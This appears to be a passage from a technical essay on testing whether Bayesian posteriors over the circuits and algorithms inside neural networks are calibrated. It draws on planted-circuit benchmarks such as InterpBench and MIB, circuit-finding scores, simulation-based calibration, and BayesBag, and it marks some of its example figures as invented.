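Whatever the analyst counts, a reliability curve compares stated probabilities with results. The analyst groups claims with similar probabilities and calculates the share in each group that turned out true. Here are invented results for 200 networks:

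| Stated probability of the top algorithm | Networks | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.60 | 50 | 29 | 0.58 |
| about 0.80 | 50 | 36 | 0.72 |
| about 0.99 | 100 | 85 | 0.85 |

The last row shows clear overconfidence, since chance would normally move that share by only about one percentage point. The gap in the middle row could easily be due to chance. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by group size, is 0.095. This value depends on how the analyst groups the claims, and *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) notes that the same calibration measure can give different answers with different numbers of groups.

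Two other scores need no groups. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, they are

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log score = average of −log(probability given to what turned out to be the case)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score. A false claim given probability 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier total, and one given 0.9999 adds 1.00, so the Brier score barely distinguishes them. The same two claims add 4.6 and 9.2 to the log total, which makes the log score better for detecting unjustified near-certainty.

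Both scores need a baseline. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) tested search methods on planted networks in which the median circuit contains 5.7% of the connections. An analyst who gave every connection in such a network a 0.057 probability of being in the circuit would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.054, but would have learned nothing about which connections matter.

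An average can also hide errors in the claims that matter most. *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) checked approximate posteriors for the links in 12 simulated graphs. More than 7,000 possible links had probabilities below 0.2, and only 1.8% of them were real. Links with probabilities above 0.8 averaged 0.99, but 93.6% were real. Those between 0.2 and 0.4 averaged 0.28, and 6.7% were real, although there were only a few dozen of them. Averaging the error over all links would make it look tiny because thousands of them are easy cases.

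### How to plant a mechanism

Tracr, the program that compiled two of the circuits in Shi and colleagues' tests, takes code written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and multilayer perceptrons can do. It converts each operation into weights, so the person who wrote the code knows which components carry out each step.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that these networks look very unlike trained ones, because most of their weights and activations are zero. They therefore trained new transformers to use the same circuits. Their method, strict interchange intervention training, works as follows:

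1. Match each component of the compiled network to a component in the same layer of a larger new transformer.
2. Swap the values of matched components between inputs in both networks, and train the new one to give the same output as the compiled one.
3. Swap the values of unmatched components too, and penalise the new network if its output changes.
4. Train it to give the right answers without any swaps.

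Step 3 is the "strict" part. Gupta and colleagues found that components outside the intended circuit often affected the output when this step was left out. They included it when training their 16 main networks, and continued until every swap in the validation data gave the intended result. InterpBench has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit.

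The InterpBench networks are more realistic than the compiled ones. Their weights are distributed similarly to those of ordinary trained networks. When the researchers used ACDC to prune networks of each type, the accuracy of the InterpBench networks also followed that of ordinary networks more closely than the accuracy of the compiled networks did.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which is broader. One part tests methods for finding circuits, and another tests methods for locating an algorithm's variables. The benchmark uses four language models, including GPT-2 small and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Their true circuits are unknown, so it measures faithfulness at several circuit sizes. It compares circuits with a planted answer in only one column of its circuit results, for an InterpBench-style network that does the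 indirect-object task.

### What circuit-finding methods score

The usual measure on planted networks is AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. A version of EAP-IG scored 0.81 on the benchmark's planted network, the highest of the original methods.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, several new entries had an average distance of 0.02 from perfect faithfulness, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. None of these entries has a score on the planted network, so the results don't show whether the new methods find the right connections more often.

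Tan and colleagues provide fuller evidence from 16 planted networks. They also limited each method to a circuit no larger than the planted one and measured precision (the share of selected connections that are in the planted circuit) and recall (the share of the planted circuit that the method selected). EAP is a faster, rougher version of EAP-IG.

| Method | Median AUROC | Median precision | Median recall |
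|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

ACDC typically missed over 40% of the planted connections despite an AUROC of 0.98. Most connections are outside the circuit and easy to rank low, which raises the AUROC. Missed connections were also the main problem in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Across 17 InterpBench tasks, EAP-IG and the paper's own regression method each made about three errors per circuit, and at least three-quarters of those errors were omissions.

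None of these measures tests calibration. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every probability would change 0.9 to 0.81 but leave the AUROC the same.

Tan and colleagues' own method comes closer to giving a posterior. They trained a graph neural network on 25 planted networks, with the circuits as labels, and it gives every connection in a new network a number between 0 and 1. Its median AUROC was 0.946. Training with an ordinary log score would push these numbers towards the posterior probability of each connection, with the training networks acting as the prior. But circuit connections are rare, so the researchers gave them extra weight. For a circuit with 5.7% of the connections, the weight would be about 16.5, and the output that minimises the loss is

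16.5p / (16.5p + 1 − p)

where p is the true probability. A connection with a 20% chance of belonging to the circuit should therefore get about 0.80. The outputs are a stand-in for a posterior, although an analyst could reverse the formula and then test whether the corrected values are calibrated.

### A test nobody has run

No published study appears to have checked the calibration of posterior probabilities over a neural network's mechanisms. The closest example is from chemistry, where *Joint Neural Posterior Estimation and Model Selection for Chemical Reaction Networks* (2026) trained a neural network to approximate the posterior over three possible reaction mechanisms. On 3,000 test simulations, the network's probabilities differed from the share of correct answers by less than 1% on average.

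A similar test for neural networks could work like this:

1. Choose several algorithms that give the same answers on a task, such as the six that Sun and Toneva coded for checking a list of numbers. If the answers differed, the analyst could identify the algorithm without looking inside the network.
2. Draw an algorithm at random for each of 200 networks, and train each network to use it, with a new random seed and new locations for its variables.
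3. Give the analyst the networks without the labels, and allow 200 interventions on each. The analyst must fix the prior, the likelihood and λ beforehand, using a separate set of planted networks.
4. Record the posterior over algorithms, the probability that each component belongs to the circuit, and predictions for 50 reserved interventions.
5. Reveal the labels and draw a reliability curve for each type of claim. The 90% credible sets should contain the planted algorithm in at least about 90% of the networks.

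Some of the networks should use an algorithm that isn't on the analyst's list, because researchers will face that situation with real networks. Repeating the test with 20 and 2,000 interventions would show whether the posterior's certainty grows faster than its accuracy.

InterpBench is currently too small to test calibration. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of its networks because each had the same circuit as one they kept. With only 16 networks, the measured accuracy of a method that is right 90% of the time would have a standard error of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for 200 networks. An InterpBench network usually took one to eight hours to train on one GPU, so 200 similar ones might take 200 to 1,600 GPU-hours. The training also doesn't always work, which is a harder problem. When Tan and colleagues tried to add 30 more programs, 21 of the resulting networks failed to reproduce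 their program's behaviour on new inputs.

### Checking the calculation first

Simulation-based calibration is an easier check that requires no networks. The analyst draws an explanation from the prior, simulates intervention results from its likelihood, and computes the posterior as if these were real data. Over many repeats, explanations given 90% posterior probability should have generated the data 90% of the time. For a continuous quantity, such as a mixing proportion, the true value should be equally likely to take any rank among posterior draws.

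A correct calculation fails only by chance, because the data come from the assumed prior and likelihood. Failure therefore points to a bug or a poor approximation, such as a GFlowNet that gives bad candidates too much probability.

The prior also has to match the simulations. *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, a paper on reconstructing evolutionary trees, describes studies in which posteriors predicted the share of correct answers when the priors matched the simulated conditions, but could be off otherwise. Researchers could tell the analyst how often they planted each algorithm, which would isolate errors in the likelihood. Keeping the frequencies secret would also test the analyst's prior.

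Passing simulation-based calibration doesn't show that the assumptions suit real data. *Posterior simulation-based calibration tests of phylogenetic dating methods* applied the check to a family tree of horseflies. Another test indicated that the model of the tree was misspecified, but most estimates were still well calibrated in the simulations. Similarly, if an analyst studying a neural network simulates independent failures at a rate of 5%, the simulations will omit the clusters of failures that prompts from the same template produce. If a method passes on simulated results but fails on planted networks, the likelihood or the list of explanations is probably wrong.

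### Why two wrong explanations can each look certain

Misspecification can make a posterior nearly certain even when the evidence is evenly balanced, as with the network that switches between two ways of adding three numbers. Suppose explanations X and Y disagree about a large set of swaps, and the network's output matches X on half of them and Y on the other half.

The analyst starts with equal priors, assumes the usual 5% error rate and tests a random sample of the disputed swaps. Each extra match multiplies an explanation's odds by 19, so even a split of 51 to 49 gives the leading explanation odds of 361 to one.

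| Disputed swaps tested | Chance that X or Y gets over 99% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% |
| 10,000 | 99.2% |

The analyst remains uncertain only if the sample splits evenly, which becomes less likely as the sample grows. Each explanation is favoured in half of the samples that don't split evenly. More data therefore makes the posterior more certain, but the choice of explanation remains just as arbitrary. Under non-identifiability, by contrast, the odds stay the same however much data is added.

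Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove a general version of this result for independent data. If two wrong models fit equally well, the posterior probability of either one ends up close to 1 half the time and close to 0 the other half. They note that researchers have met this problem in reconstructing evolutionary trees, in neuroscience, and in economics.

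The same can happen when X and Y fit almost equally well. If X matches 52% of the disputed swaps and the analyst tests 100, Y still gets a posterior above 99% in about 31% of samples. With 10,000 swaps, the analyst would almost always favour X, but X would be wrong on 48% of the disputed swaps.

### Averaging posteriors over resampled data

Huggins and Miller's remedy is to compute the posterior many times on resampled data and average the results. They call this BayesBag. From N intervention results, the analyst draws M with replacement, computes the posterior, and repeats this B times:

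p_bag(e|T) = (1/B) Σ p(e|T_b)

T_b is one resampled dataset, and about 100 resamples are normally enough. Let N be the number of results in the original data and M the number in each resample. When two wrong models fit equally well and M equals N, the bagged probability of either model is equally likely to end up anywhere between 0 and 1. If M instead grows more slowly than N but faster than the square root of N, that probability settles at one half.

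Suppose 52 of 100 disputed swaps match X. The ordinary posterior gives odds of about 130,000 to one, but the bagged probabilities are much less extreme:

| Size of each resample | Bagged probability of X |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66 |
| 79, or N^0.95 | 0.64 |
| 32, or N^0.75 | 0.59 |

Huggins and Miller recommend N^0.95 as a default, and something like N^0.75 if the models are probably badly wrong and there is plenty of data. However, when one of the models is right, the bagged probabilities are slightly less decisive than they should be.

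Bagging should take little extra computation for explanations of neural networks, because the analyst can reuse the likelihood of each result and doesn't have to run new interventions. If the prompts come from templates, the analyst should resample whole templates. The output is an average of posteriors, so it isn't the posterior for any one dataset. It also differs from the inclusion frequencies that Parekh and others report, which use no likelihood.

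Some evidence from causal graphs suggests that resampling can improve calibration. *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) compared ways of estimating the probability of each link in simulated graphs. With small samples, a bootstrap with an adjusted sample size had Brier scores of about 0.04 to 0.05, compared with 0.10 to 0.12 without resampling or without the adjustment. With 10,240 observations, all the methods scored below 0.02. The link probabilities are frequencies from repeated searches, so the study supports resampling in general more than it supports BayesBag.

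Resampling can't add a missing explanation. In the example with two attention heads, every resample would produce the same tie on the double ablation, so bagging wouldn't reveal the third head.

### When the planted answer isn't the only good one

A planted network may also have other valid explanations, since a circuit can work well without closely matching the planted one. In Tan and colleagues' tests, masks trained to preserve behaviour overlapped with the planted circuits about as much as the graph neural network's choices did (average precision 0.51 and 0.49), but the masks reproduced the full network's behaviour much better (average distance 0.05 and 0.18).

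If a posterior gives 50% to the planted circuit and 50% to an equally good one, scoring that accepts only the planted circuit would count half the probability as an error. Before revealing the labels, researchers could choose tests for whether a circuit is equivalent to the planted one, and then accept any circuit that passes. They would have to apply the same tests to every method, because very lenient tests would make almost any posterior look accurate.

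The type of ablation can also distort the test. Gupta and colleagues trained their networks with swaps between inputs, and found that components outside the planted circuit can affect the output when zero ablation replaces the swaps. Geng and colleagues took ten InterpBench networks and compared each planted circuit with altered circuits of the same size. When the faithfulness score used resampling, the circuit that did worse on new prompts scored higher in 0% to 9% of pairs, and the losses averaged less than half a percentage point. With zero ablation, the worse circuit scored higher in 72% of pairs in one network, with an average loss of 61 points. A posterior based on zero ablation would probably fail the calibration test on that network, but that failure might not show how it would perform on an ordinary network.

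### From planted networks to trained ones

A method that passes a calibration test on these networks could still fail on a language model. InterpBench networks perform one task each, and the largest that Tan and colleagues tested had 1,520 connections, compared with about 32,500 in GPT-2 small. Training also discourages backups, because a component that restored the old answer after a swap would increase the loss. These networks would therefore provide a weak test of a likelihood designed for backup heads. Researchers could plant backups by writing programs that compute the same value twice and specifying when the second copy takes over.

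An adjustment that calibrates scores on planted networks could fail on a language model, as similar adjustments in genetics have failed when transferred between types of cell. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) compared six ways of scoring links between genes with the results of experiments that disrupted the genes. The calibration errors were large, from 0.27 to 0.47, and adjusting the scores to match the experimental results reduced the errors to between 0.06 and 0.08. But adjustments made on one type of cell gave errors of 0.32 to 0.42 on another, compared with at most 0.03 for adjustments made on the second type's own data.

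For some narrow claims, researchers can find the right answer in a trained network by trying every possibility. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and five similar models that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential attention heads in each model, using 2,048 pairs of prompts. A subset counted as sufficient if copying its activations from one prompt to another changed the answer as predicted often enough. The smallest sufficient subset had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models.

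An analyst could use a few hundred interventions to estimate the probability that two heads are sufficient, then compare that estimate with the result of exhaustive testing. Repeating this across many models and tasks would test calibration on trained networks. The exhaustive result would show only which heads are sufficient, not which algorithm they carry out.

He and colleagues themselves avoid posteriors. They use certificates, which assert a claim only when the evidence is strong enough to keep the chance of a false assertion below a chosen level α, whatever the true mechanism is. On average, this takes at least

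log(1/α) / D

interventions, where D is the average information that each intervention gives against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false. If α is 5% and D is 0.01, the minimum is about 300. If D is zero, no number of interventions is enough.

Researchers certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. A certificate limits how often researchers assert something false, and it requires neither a prior nor a complete list of explanations. But it doesn't give the probability of each remaining explanation, so an analyst can't use it to weight the explanations' predictions.
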